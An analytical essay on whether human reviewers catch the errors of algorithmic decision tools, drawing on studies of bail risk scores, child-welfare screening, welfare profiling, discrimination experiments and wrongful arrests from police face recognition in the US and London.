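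Suppose two benefit claimants have identical records, including one missed appointment. One overslept, and the other was at her son's hospital bed. The agency could add a field for hospital visits, but eventually a claimant will have a good reason that no field covers. More data would sort claimants into smaller groups, but the system would still judge each claimant as a member of a group. A caseworker can ask why the claimant missed the appointment and decide whether the reason is good enough. Solove and Matsumi (2024) make the related point that automated decisions rely too heavily on what can be counted, which matters most when a decision requires a moral judgement about someone.

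Frederick Schauer, a legal philosopher whose account Binns draws on, doubted that anyone can judge without generalising. A caseworker who believes the story about the hospital is generalising from experience of who tells the truth. Technology has also weakened part of the argument for human judgement, since a language model can ask a claimant for her reasons and respond to one its designers never anticipated. The argument now depends more on whether a person should have to take moral responsibility for the decision.

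Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, maintains that only human judgement can provide individual justice, but that this justice has to fit with treating people consistently and some people may get more of it than others. The British Home Office used a "streaming tool" that rated the risk of visa applications, partly by nationality, before officials decided them. The Justice Gap reports that the immigration inspector, David Bolt, feared that officials were relying on general indicators instead of the merits of each case. The Home Office dropped the tool in 2020 after a legal challenge.

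An official also needs the power to make an exception. As *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) points out, requiring human oversight doesn't provide that power, because a rule in software stays strict until somebody redesigns the system.

Green largely agrees with Binns, whom he cites, and would leave decisions that need a lot of discretion mostly or entirely to people. He objects to policies that give an official a score and ask for a signature. People who have seen a risk score tend to give risk more weight, often without noticing. Green thinks one promising remedy is to have officials reach a preliminary decision before they see the score. But they would have to study every case properly, which would use up much of the time the software was supposed to save.

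## Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Green's objection to giving an official a score and asking for a signature depends on the claim that most officials can't tell a bad score from a good one. Anyone who defends official discretion has to assume that at least some of them can. Researchers have tested this on judges, child-welfare staff, bank employees and others, and found that some reviewers do well but many make overrides that are no better than chance.

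### A bail score in Wisconsin

The strongest courtroom evidence comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides after an arrest whether to release the person on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score based on age and criminal history, estimates how likely the person is to miss court or commit a new crime. A formula turns the estimates into a recommendation.

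*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The judge saw the PSA's recommendation in only half of the cases, chosen at random.

Researchers can't count the judge's mistakes directly, because they can't observe how a person who had to post bail would have behaved if released without it. The random split solves much of this problem, because both groups should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released without bail. If the judge releases 20 more of these people in the group with scores, the judge must also have demanded about 20 fewer needless bails there. The researchers can therefore tell whether the score reduces mistakes without knowing how many the judge makes in total.

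Seeing the PSA's recommendation did not significantly change the judge's error rate, although the judge's decisions matched the recommendation about six percentage points more often. The judge still went against the PSA in roughly 30% of cases, usually to be more lenient. Following the PSA alone would have produced worse results than the judge's decisions, because more people who would not have offended would have had to post cash bail.

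How much worse the PSA did than the judge depends on how bad a needless bail is compared with a release that ends in a new crime. The judge did clearly better when a needless bail counted as at least 1.78 times as bad. At lower weights the data didn't show which did better, and the PSA didn't do better at any weight.

The judge spared some people needless bail, which defenders of discretion can cite. But the judge did equally well without the score, so the trial supports leaving the decision to a judge more than buying a score and having a judge check it.

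### What an override rate can show

Few agencies run trials like this. Officials and campaigners usually quote how often staff override the system instead. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to score the risk that a woman who has reported abuse by a partner will be abused again. Officers can raise the score by hand. A 2014 study found that they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. Officials gave about the same figure a decade later in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a *New York Times* investigation.

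Polish jobcentres overrode their system even less often. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, they used a computer-based interview between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into profiles, which determined what help each person could apply for. Clerks could reject the assigned profile, but early figures in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* suggest they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases.

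The Spanish rate alone can't prove that an algorithm is making the decision, though Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* treats it as proof. In an invented example, a system flags 1,000 people for a penalty, 100 of them wrongly, and three offices review the flags.

| | Total overrides | Wrong flags overturned (of 100) | Right flags overturned (of 900) | Mistakes left |
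|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Office A | 50 | 45 | 5 | 60 |
| Office B | 50 | 5 | 45 | 140 |
| Office C | 300 | 90 | 210 | 220 |

The last column adds the wrong flags an office kept to the correct flags it threw out. Offices A and B both override 5% of flags. Office A catches nearly half the system's mistakes and makes few of its own. Office B does no better than if it picked flags to override at random, and it leaves more mistakes than if nobody had checked.

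Office C overrides six times as often and catches nearly every wrong flag, but it also lets off 210 people who deserved the penalty. Anyone who thinks a wrongful penalty is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a missed one should still prefer Office C to having no reviewer.

Judging a reviewer therefore requires knowing both how often they override the system when it is wrong and how often they override it when it is right. If only 10 of the 1,000 flags were wrong, a perfect reviewer would override 1% of the flags, about as often as the Polish clerks did. The Polish profiles are unlikely to have been that accurate. According to HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, they relied on questions such as what someone's main obstacle to finding work was, which had 22 permitted answers.

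A low override rate limits how many mistakes reviewers can catch. The Star reports that 14% of the women whom VioGén scored as low risk said they had been harmed again, or 140 out of every 1,000. If officers raised the score for 5% of those 1,000, they would reach 50 women, and even if they chose perfectly, they would miss 90 of the 140. A low score doesn't rule out further harm, though, and some of the 90 may have shown no sign that an officer could have noticed.

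The same investigation found that, of 98 murdered women whose cases a judicial review had examined, 55 had scored negligible or low. Interpreting this figure also requires knowing what share of all women assessed receive those scores. If most do, many victims will come from that group even when the score works fairly well.

Sometimes nobody can say which decisions were wrong, because reasonable people may disagree about what help an unemployed person should get or whether a claimant had a good excuse. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, avoids this problem by testing whether the same applicant would receive a different decision if the algorithm's score were different. If the scores vary for arbitrary reasons and the decisions vary with them, the reviewers are passing on the machine's noise, regardless of whether the machine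 or the reviewer was right about the applicant.

### When the child-welfare score was wrong

A software fault in Allegheny County's child-welfare tool gave researchers a rare chance to see what staff do when a score is wrong. The tool gives each family reported to the county's hotline a score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child will be placed outside the home reaches 18, the screen labels an investigation mandatory, but a call worker can still close the case with a supervisor's approval. For some time after the launch in August 2016, part of the database wrongly returned zeros, so the software calculated some scores from incomplete family histories.

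De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores for 11,802 referrals and compared them with the scores the workers had seen. The workers overrode 34% of the mandatory labels by not investigating the case. They overrode 43% of the mandatory labels that were mistaken, so they must have overridden fewer than 34% of the correct ones.

Workers could therefore tell the difference to some extent, though more than half of the mistaken labels still led to an investigation. Some of those investigations were probably warranted. A family that should have scored 17 would count as mislabeled here, and the workers investigated about 45% of all referrals.

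Workers did better when the score was too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the rest. The social workers who then visited the homes offered services to more than half of the families whose score was too low and to 15% of the others. Families who should have had the mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score was displayed, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

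This is good evidence that trained staff don't simply obey a score. But the workers were correcting a miscalculation, and they had the family's real history in another system. The fault doesn't show whether they could do the harder task of noticing when a correctly calculated score is a poor forecast of what will happen to a particular child.

A later study of the same tool, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, also favours the workers. It found that, over four years of decisions, the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated, and that the workers reduced the gap to 9%.

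### Most judges do worse than the score they override

The most discouraging evidence on human review comes from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges there who saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain each defendant. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

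A lenient judge will release more people who go on to offend than a strict one, even if both are equally good at judging risk. To separate skill from leniency, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many would have offended or missed court if the judge had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Some of those people had stayed in jail, so the researchers estimated their behaviour from similar defendants whom other judges had released. This works reasonably well because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random.

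About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the share of released defendants who offended or missed court was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random. About 10% of judges did better than the algorithm.

The better judges resembled the others in demographics, politics and experience, but were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. To see what they did differently, Angelova and colleagues trained a second algorithm to imitate the judges' decisions using only the information behind the original score. The better judges outperformed the algorithm's imitation of them, so they were probably making good use of information the score lacked. The weaker judges did worse than the imitation of them, which suggests that whatever else they considered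 made their decisions worse.

In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors, including race. The weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated cases. Their release rate fell by up to 12 percentage points after they heard about a different defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, reports that judges also commonly pay too much attention to the current charge, so they release high-risk people accused of something minor and treat low-risk people accused of something serious as dangerous.

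The law in this city allows bail judges to consider only whether a defendant will offend or fail to appear, so a judge who predicts badly can't easily be defended on the grounds that judges should consider more than risk. Mercy isn't supposed to affect these decisions, though it may justify an override in a benefits office.

A score did worse than the judge in Wisconsin but better than nine in ten judges elsewhere. The two studies differed in their places and tools, and also in what they compared. The Dane County trial tested the PSA's recommendations as they stood, including how often they recommended cash bail. The other study removed that factor by holding the release rate constant. A score can be better than a judge at ranking defendants by risk and still recommend bail for too many of them. If one judge in ten can beat a score, the result of a trial in one county may also depend on which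 judge hears the cases.

### Advice that suits the reviewer

Reviewers might also fail by accepting the machine's biases or adding their own. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this on 1,411 people working in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). Each participant chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs, and was paid according to how well one of their chosen applicants performed.

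About a third of the participants decided alone. Another third received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received advice from an AI that took both into account and favoured men and Germans, and the researchers told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Even when the AI rated one applicant much higher than the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, whichever AI gave it. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard a machine's advice even when it is good.

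Participants rejected the advice nearly half the time, but the discriminatory advice still influenced their decisions because they weren't rejecting the prejudiced part in particular. Participants who decided alone favoured women, but those with the discriminatory AI favoured men. The fair AI removed the preference for women but not the bias over nationality.

The experiment was a game with small payments, and the applicants were strangers described by six facts, the same ones the AI had used. An official who can visit a home or ask a question has a better chance of catching an error.

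Prejudice could also survive human review through selective adherence, where reviewers follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype, but the evidence for this is mixed. In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments from the Netherlands in which participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. In the second experiment, participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance, from either source, if the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority that is often negatively stereotyped.

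The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities falsely accused many families of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination, in which case the improvement may not last.

Some real decisions fit the pattern. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for black defendants than for white ones. They found no comparable difference among child-welfare workers in Allegheny County.

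### What good reviewers have

The child-welfare workers and the better bail judges did well largely because they had information that the machine lacked. An agency can provide this kind of information by letting reviewers see the original records, not just a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it also helped that Allegheny's workers had learned the job before the tool arrived. Someone who has always worked with a score may never learn to read a case file without one.

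Showing reviewers more about how the machine reached its result may not help them catch its mistakes. Allegheny's tool displayed only a number. If it had also listed the facts behind the number, workers might have spotted the fault sooner, or they might have trusted the list and stopped opening the original records.

Reviewers also need time. Spanish officers raise VioGén's scores less often when they feel overworked, according to an account by the system's outside auditors in the AI Incident Database. Polish clerks mostly lacked the time to consider each decision in detail. A reviewer with good records but no time to open them is in much the same position as the participants in the Commission's experiment.

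Feedback is harder to provide. *Man and machine* notes that human predictions were considerably less accurate in studies where people did not immediately learn whether they had been right. Professionals in the Commission's experiment complained that they never found out whether they had been right, and EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance. But a bail judge can learn only how the people who were released behaved. Jailing someone who would have behaved well never shows up as a mistake, so a judge who is too strict may go on believing that every detention was necessary.

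Feedback isn't always enough to teach people to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people failed to learn this even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

Many agencies don't collect the information they would need to give feedback. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited Barcelona's public employment agency, where staff search a database with commercial software and then choose which candidates to put forward to employers. Staff had no set criteria for that final choice and kept no record of their reasons, and the agency didn't systematically collect data on what happened to the candidates afterwards. Without this information, nobody can tell whether the staff are correcting the software's mistakes or adding to them.

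One remedy would be to mix test cases into reviewers' work, using cases to which the agency already knows the answer. Airport security does this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags. The agency could then measure how often reviewers override the system when it is wrong and when it is right, and tell each reviewer the result the same day. Reviewers might behave differently if they could recognise the tests, so the cases would have to look real.

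### Permission to disagree

A reviewer who spots a mistake may still let it stand. Polish clerks feared repercussions from their supervisors if someone later questioned an override. Allegheny's workers needed a supervisor's approval to override a mandatory label, but they still overrode it in a third of cases. The formal barrier was higher in Allegheny, so how staff expected their managers to react probably mattered more.

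An algorithm can also protect the person who follows it from blame. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they didn't. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30–40% more common, probably because a judge who releases someone on a tool's advice has less to fear if that person commits a crime. A recommendation could reduce that fear even if the judge learned nothing from it about the defendant.

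Public pressure can push judges the other way. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges soon returned to normal, and rates of defendants' misconduct hardly changed. In some laboratory studies, holding people accountable for their decisions has reduced automation bias, but the effect presumably depends on whether they have to answer for every mistake or only for those the press reports.

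Clear instructions would also help. VioGén's auditors warned that unless officers have clear instructions on when to intervene, a woman's score may depend on which officer takes her report. The professionals in the Commission's experiment asked for guidance on when to override. Such guidance still has to let reviewers consider facts that the rules don't cover.

### Reviewing a language model

Almost all of this evidence concerns systems that produce a number or a short recommendation. A language model can write a whole case summary with reasons, so a reviewer has to decide whether the reasons are true and whether the conclusion follows from them. This could make mistakes easier to catch, because a caseworker can look up a false statement about someone's income, but it could also make them harder to catch, because a fluent explanation gives a busy official less reason to look anything up.

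Some direct evidence comes from medicine. In 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave doctors in Pakistan advice from ChatGPT on a set of invented patients, and for half of the doctors they planted mistakes in some of the advice. Those doctors averaged about 73% on diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for doctors who received sound advice, even though all of them had been trained to use AI and were free to ignore the advice, as most reviewers are.

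Evidence from state enforcement is thinner. Ben-Michael and colleagues had Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024, decide the Dane County bail cases alone, and it did worse than the judge. No judge reviewed Llama's decisions, so the result doesn't show whether a judge would catch a language model's mistakes. Models have also improved a great deal since then. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) examines how public services choose which AI outputs to send to a person, but it includes no observations of reviewers at work.

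Better models will make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) found that stricter face recognition settings left fewer false matches, but people were worse at catching them.

Agencies may have to plan before anyone has measured how well their reviewers correct errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in American food benefits, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that AI flags, and also tests 60% and 100%. Even if reviewers corrected every real error flagged, 21 jurisdictions would meet the target for payment errors if staff reviewed only what the AI flagged, and 27 would if staff also carried out ordinary checks, because the AI misses some errors.

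## Police face recognition and the officer's check

Face recognition should be one of the easier systems for a person to check. An officer has to decide only whether two pictures show the same person, and can often settle that with an identity card or a call to a bank, whereas a bail judge has to predict what someone will do if released. Police in London now seem to correct the system's few mistakes on the street within minutes. In several American cases, though, police jailed the wrong person because nobody made such a check.

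### Searching a photograph and scanning a crowd

Face recognition software turns a picture of a face into a long list of numbers, called a template, and measures how close that template is to others. Two pictures of the same person usually give close templates, but pictures of two people who look alike can too, especially if one picture is dark, blurred or taken from above.

In a photograph search, police compare a picture of an unknown suspect with a database of known people. The Metropolitan Police usually gets these pictures from CCTV, mobile phones or members of the public and compares them with its custody photographs. If the system indicates a match, a person always reviews it and decides whether they agree. American police forces commonly call the result an investigative lead, meaning that an officer should find other evidence before arresting anyone.

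Many systems list the closest faces in the database whether or not the suspect is in it. If he isn't, every face on the list is wrong, and the one at the top belongs to the innocent person who looks most like him. A "93% match" describes how similar two templates are, not how likely it is that police have found the right man.

Live face recognition compares the face of everyone who walks past a camera against a watchlist, and alerts officers when the similarity passes a set threshold. An officer looks at the two pictures, decides whether to stop the person, and can then ask for a name and documents. The Metropolitan Police draws up each watchlist no more than 24 hours in advance and deletes it afterwards. It also deletes the face templates of passers-by who don't match. The force is also testing a handheld version that lets a few trained officers identify someone in front of them, as American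 immigration agents do with a phone app.

The software may be the same for live alerts and photograph searches, but an officer responding to a live alert talks to the person before deciding whether to make an arrest. After a photograph search, the arrest may be the first time anyone from the police meets the suspect.

### Angela Lipps

ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) describes a lawsuit that Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, filed against the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and one of its detectives, Lucas Heck. A woman had used a fake identity card at several banks in the Fargo area. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the card's photograph through face recognition software, which picked out a picture of Lipps on social media as a possible lead. Heck then asked for a warrant. In July 2025, police arrested Lipps, who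 had never been to North Dakota, outside her home.

The choice of the fake card's photo should have worried someone, because a fraudster can put anybody's face on a card. Even a perfect match between that photo and Lipps would not have shown that she was the woman in the bank. The banks' cameras had filmed that woman, and according to the complaint she had a different build, features and tattoos than Lipps.

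The complaint says Heck didn't investigate properly before asking for the warrant. He isn't accused of using the software himself. One force produced the lead and another acted on it, which makes it easy for each to assume that the other has checked. Bank records showing that Lipps was in Tennessee at the time of the crimes later helped to end the case. Investigators could have looked for such records before her arrest.

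Once Lipps was in custody, the mistake became harder to correct. A Tennessee jail held her for months while authorities there dealt with alleged probation violations from an older, unrelated case. In October officers took her to North Dakota, where she couldn't pay a $100,000 bond. Each step had its own officials and paperwork, and none of the officials was mainly concerned with whether she was the woman in the footage until her lawyer produced the records.

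News reports disagree about how long Lipps was in jail. Ratanpal (2026), in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*, gives six months, while Fox (2026), in *The Digital Panopticon*, gives more than five. Prosecutors dropped the charges and Lipps left jail on 24 December. Even if she had been arrested on 1 July, she would have been held for only 176 days, so Fox's figure fits the dates and six months is rounded up. The probation matter accounts for some of that time, although she was jailed on the Fargo warrant.

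Lipps lost her home and her car. At a press conference in March 2026, Fargo's police chief at the time conceded "investigative errors" and said the force should not have used the tool, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026). But the city denies all her allegations and has asked the court to dismiss the case for good.

### Alain Vizcay Osorio

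On 30 August 2024, a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The teller refused and the man left. *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN* (Uniting Now, 2026) recounts what happened next, based on the lawsuit. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the bank's security camera through face recognition software. The software returned an old booking photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and someone else's Facebook profile.

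Only one man had stood at the counter, so at least one of these results was wrong. The lawsuit doesn't explain why Kilmer chose Osorio. It alleges that the suspect and Osorio had little in common beyond being Black men with facial hair, and that Kilmer did nothing more to confirm the match. Police arrested and jailed Osorio. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after he showed that he had not been at the bank.

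Osorio sued Kilmer, and on 6 November 2026 S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, let the case proceed. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), he ruled that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime. He also refused, at this stage, to give Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from being sued unless they broke clearly established law. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) adds that, in the court's view, a detective can't let software decide whether there is probable cause, the level of evidence police need for an arrest.

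The ruling doesn't establish what Kilmer did, because courts usually assume at this stage of a case that the facts in a complaint are true, and he denies wrongdoing. Other judges are free to disagree with the ruling. Still, it gives detectives a personal reason to check a match, which few reviewers in other systems have.

### What the judge signing the warrant knows

A judge asked to sign an arrest warrant could in principle catch the mistake, but mainly sees what the police write down. Meredith thought there was good reason to believe that a judge would have refused the Osorio warrant if Kilmer had explained how he reached his conclusion.

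The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) makes a similar complaint on behalf of Robert Dillon. Police arrested him in Florida in 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a restaurant, after software reported a 93% match. The suspect was supposedly a "regular" at the restaurant, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the warrant application left out the poor quality of the picture and a search of number-plate records that found no sign of his cars in the area.

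According to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*, police in an Ohio murder case cited an "identification" in an affidavit without saying that it came from face recognition. Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* reports that the trial judge compared the match to an anonymous informant's tip and threw out the evidence from the resulting search. An appeals court reversed that ruling in September 2025. American courts therefore haven't settled how much police must tell a judge about a match. A New Jersey legislative committee has backed a bill to limit the use of matches in arrest warrants. Jones (2026), in *The Face of Criminality*, proposes requiring police to get a warrant before using face recognition.

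### Rules that officers already had

More rules may not be enough, because police in several of these cases already had the right rule. Under Florence's policy, a match is only a lead. In Reno, Nevada, an officer arrested Killinger after a face match. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, Killinger's lawyers say the officer later testified that such an arrest required corroboration and that there had been none.

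The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the system used in the Dillon case, told ABC News for *Man sues law enforcement* (2026) that results are "never 'matches'" and that its training makes this clear. It said liability rests only with the officer who relied on a result. This resembles the crumple zone that Elish describes, with the owner of the system blaming the person at the end of the chain. The sheriff has a better case than most owners because the officer could have checked where Dillon was. But an agency that supplies face searches to police across a state could also ask for evidence beyond the face search before an arrest, or suspend access for forces that have none. Fox proposes a different incentive for licence-plate readers by letting people sue the companies that make them.

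### Looking again at the same face

The simplest check is to compare the two pictures, but people are bad at this when they don't know the person. In 2015 David White and colleagues tested it with software that screened passport applications for fraud. Participants saw a photograph and a list of similar faces the software had found in a large database, and had to pick out the same person, if present. They were wrong more than half the time with adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, so practice alone hadn't helped. Specially trained facial examiners did about 20 percentage points better.

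The reviewer's task is hard partly because the software has already removed the faces that are easy to rule out, leaving a few that look like the suspect. Knowing the software's answer can also sway the reviewer. John Howard and colleagues found in 2020 that people were more inclined to judge two faces to be the same person if they were told that an algorithm had matched them.

A trained reviewer who works independently can still add a lot. In 2018 P. Jonathon Phillips and colleagues combined the separate ratings of facial examiners and algorithms, and found that one examiner together with the best algorithm was more accurate than two examiners. The examiners had judged the faces without seeing the algorithm's score, whereas a detective who reviews a search result already knows that the algorithm selected that face.

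### Why the witness is not independent

Police often show the matched person's photograph to a witness, usually among pictures of other people. The witness is likely to choose the face that looks most like the culprit, and the software chose the matched photograph for the same reason. If the witness picks that photograph, the two identifications are less independent than they seem.

Suppose, for illustration, that a witness would pick the real thief 80% of the time and wrongly pick an ordinary stranger 5% of the time. If police initially thought there was a 50% chance that the suspect was guilty, the witness's choice would raise it to 94%. But if the suspect is a lookalike whom the software found among millions of people, the witness might wrongly pick him 50% of the time. The same choice would then raise the chance of guilt from 50% to only 62%. Officers who treat the match and the witness's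 choice as separate evidence overestimate the chance of guilt, because both rest on the same resemblance.

The identification was even weaker in the wrongful arrest in Detroit that Ben Green discusses. Police suspected Robert Williams of stealing watches in 2018, and a security contractor picked out his photograph. The contractor hadn't seen the theft and had only watched the shop's video. In 2023, after a face search, a carjacking victim picked Porcha Woodruff from a set of photographs, and Detroit police arrested her when she was eight months pregnant. The ACLU supported her lawsuit in its *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024).

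When Detroit settled with Williams in 2024, it agreed that its police would not arrest anyone based solely on a face match, or on a match followed directly by a photo line-up. Useful corroboration has to come from something other than the face, such as a phone's location, a fingerprint or the stolen goods. Meredith's ruling requires corroboration, but a detective who gets a witness to identify the person the software matched may believe he has it.

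### How many wrongful arrests there are

CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen known American cases of wrongful arrest involving facial recognition. Recording Law's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Facial Recognition Arrest (2026)* (2026) reports that the ACLU counts Dillon's case as at least the fifteenth.

Comparing this handful of cases with the very large number of searches police run, as defenders of the technology sometimes do, makes the error rate look misleadingly small. The count of cases is incomplete because a case becomes known only if the person learns that police used face recognition and then finds a lawyer or a reporter. Someone whose affidavit says "identification" may never find out, and someone who pleads guilty to get out of jail probably won't be counted. The number of searches is also unsuitable because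 most searches never lead to an arrest.

In an invented example, police run 100,000 searches, which lead to 5,000 arrests. Fifty of those arrests are of the wrong person, and five of the fifty become public. Dividing the five known cases by the number of searches gives an error rate of 0.005%, but 1% of the arrests are of the wrong person, a rate 200 times as high.

Critics can't calculate an error rate from the known lawsuits, because those include only cases where the detective's check failed. When a detective sees that the tattoos don't match and closes the file, nobody sues. An agency could find out how well its detectives check results by recording every search, what the detective did with the result and how the case ended. The first two would be easy to collect.

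### Live cameras in London

Live face recognition leaves better records, because police can count alerts and usually find out at once whether they were right. Early results were poor. In the London trials of 2018 and 2019, Fussey and Murray could confirm only eight of 42 matches. Officers dismissed 16 of the matches as not credible and believed the other 26. They lost four of those people in the crowd and stopped 22, of whom 14 turned out to be the wrong person. Checking the screen had removed many doubtful matches, but most of the people officers stopped were still not on the list.

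The force preferred to divide its false alerts by the number of people who had walked past the cameras, which gave an error rate of about 0.1%. Both calculations can be correct, as the base-rate example showed, but an officer deciding how much to trust an alert needs to know what share of alerts are false.

The numbers have since improved greatly, even by the less favorable measure. The table uses the Metropolitan Police's own figures, from *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) and *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. The last row shows a trial by London's railway police, described in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026).

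| | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, September 2024 to September 2025 | More than 3 million | 10 | 962 |
| Fixed cameras in Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | More than 470,000 | 1 | 173 |
| Railway police trial | More than 500,000 | 1 | 0 |

The force did not give the total number of alerts when it announced the annual figures. But if each of the 962 arrests began with a correct alert, at most about 1% of alerts were false, whereas a large majority were false in the trials.

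Officers never stopped four of the ten people in the false alerts, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. Ten cases are too few to say much about how well officers judge the pictures, but stopping six of the ten is not much better than White's participants did. The protection seems to come from the conversation on the street. The force says that no false alert from its live cameras has led to an arrest.

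Most of the improvement must have come from the software and its settings, because better reviewers can't reduce how many false alerts reach them. A stricter threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more wanted people. When the National Physical Laboratory tested the system in 2023, it recognised about 89% of the volunteers on a watchlist at the setting police used. At that setting the laboratory found no significant difference in errors between ethnic groups, but at looser settings the system produced more false alerts for Black people.

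The railway trial shows that accuracy alone doesn't make a face recognition camera worth having. The trial cost £320,000 and made one mistake in half a million faces, but it led directly to no arrests. A camera can only find people who are on the watchlist and walk past it.

### When a correct alert is the problem

Now that false alerts are rare, the main dispute in Britain is about the people the system identifies correctly. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2025, police stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found that three had breached their conditions. The other 27 alerts count as successes in the statistics, although those people had apparently done nothing wrong that day. Big Brother Watch (2025), a British privacy group, objected that most of the people the cameras flagged that year were not wanted for arrest.

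Police can fairly argue that checking on a convicted sex offender is part of their job. In Lewisham in July 2025, an alert led officers to a man whom a court had banned from hiding his internet history after a conviction for stalking. He was using a private browser, and he went to prison for 20 months. Officers can also visit such people at home, but visits take staff time, and checks like these become routine when they take less of it. An officer's check that an alert is correct does not limit who goes on the watchlist.

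The London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026) says police face recognition disproportionately affects Black and brown Londoners. With ten false alerts a year in more than three million scans, unequal error rates could explain little of that disparity. It would depend far more on where police put the cameras and whom they put on the watchlist, and an officer looking at a single alert can't correct either.

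### The law in Britain

The leading British ruling concerns decisions made before an officer checks a match. South Wales Police had run more than 60 live trials over two years, scanning an estimated 500,000 faces, according to the journalist Adam Green. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged the force in court, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal held that it had acted unlawfully. The court found that the force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. It also found that the force hadn't done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

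The force had argued that an officer checks every alert before anyone is stopped. The judges did not think this check was enough to meet the force's equality duty, because people also make mistakes, and courts have long known that they misidentify faces. The court did not ban live face recognition, and forces rewrote their policies and kept using it.

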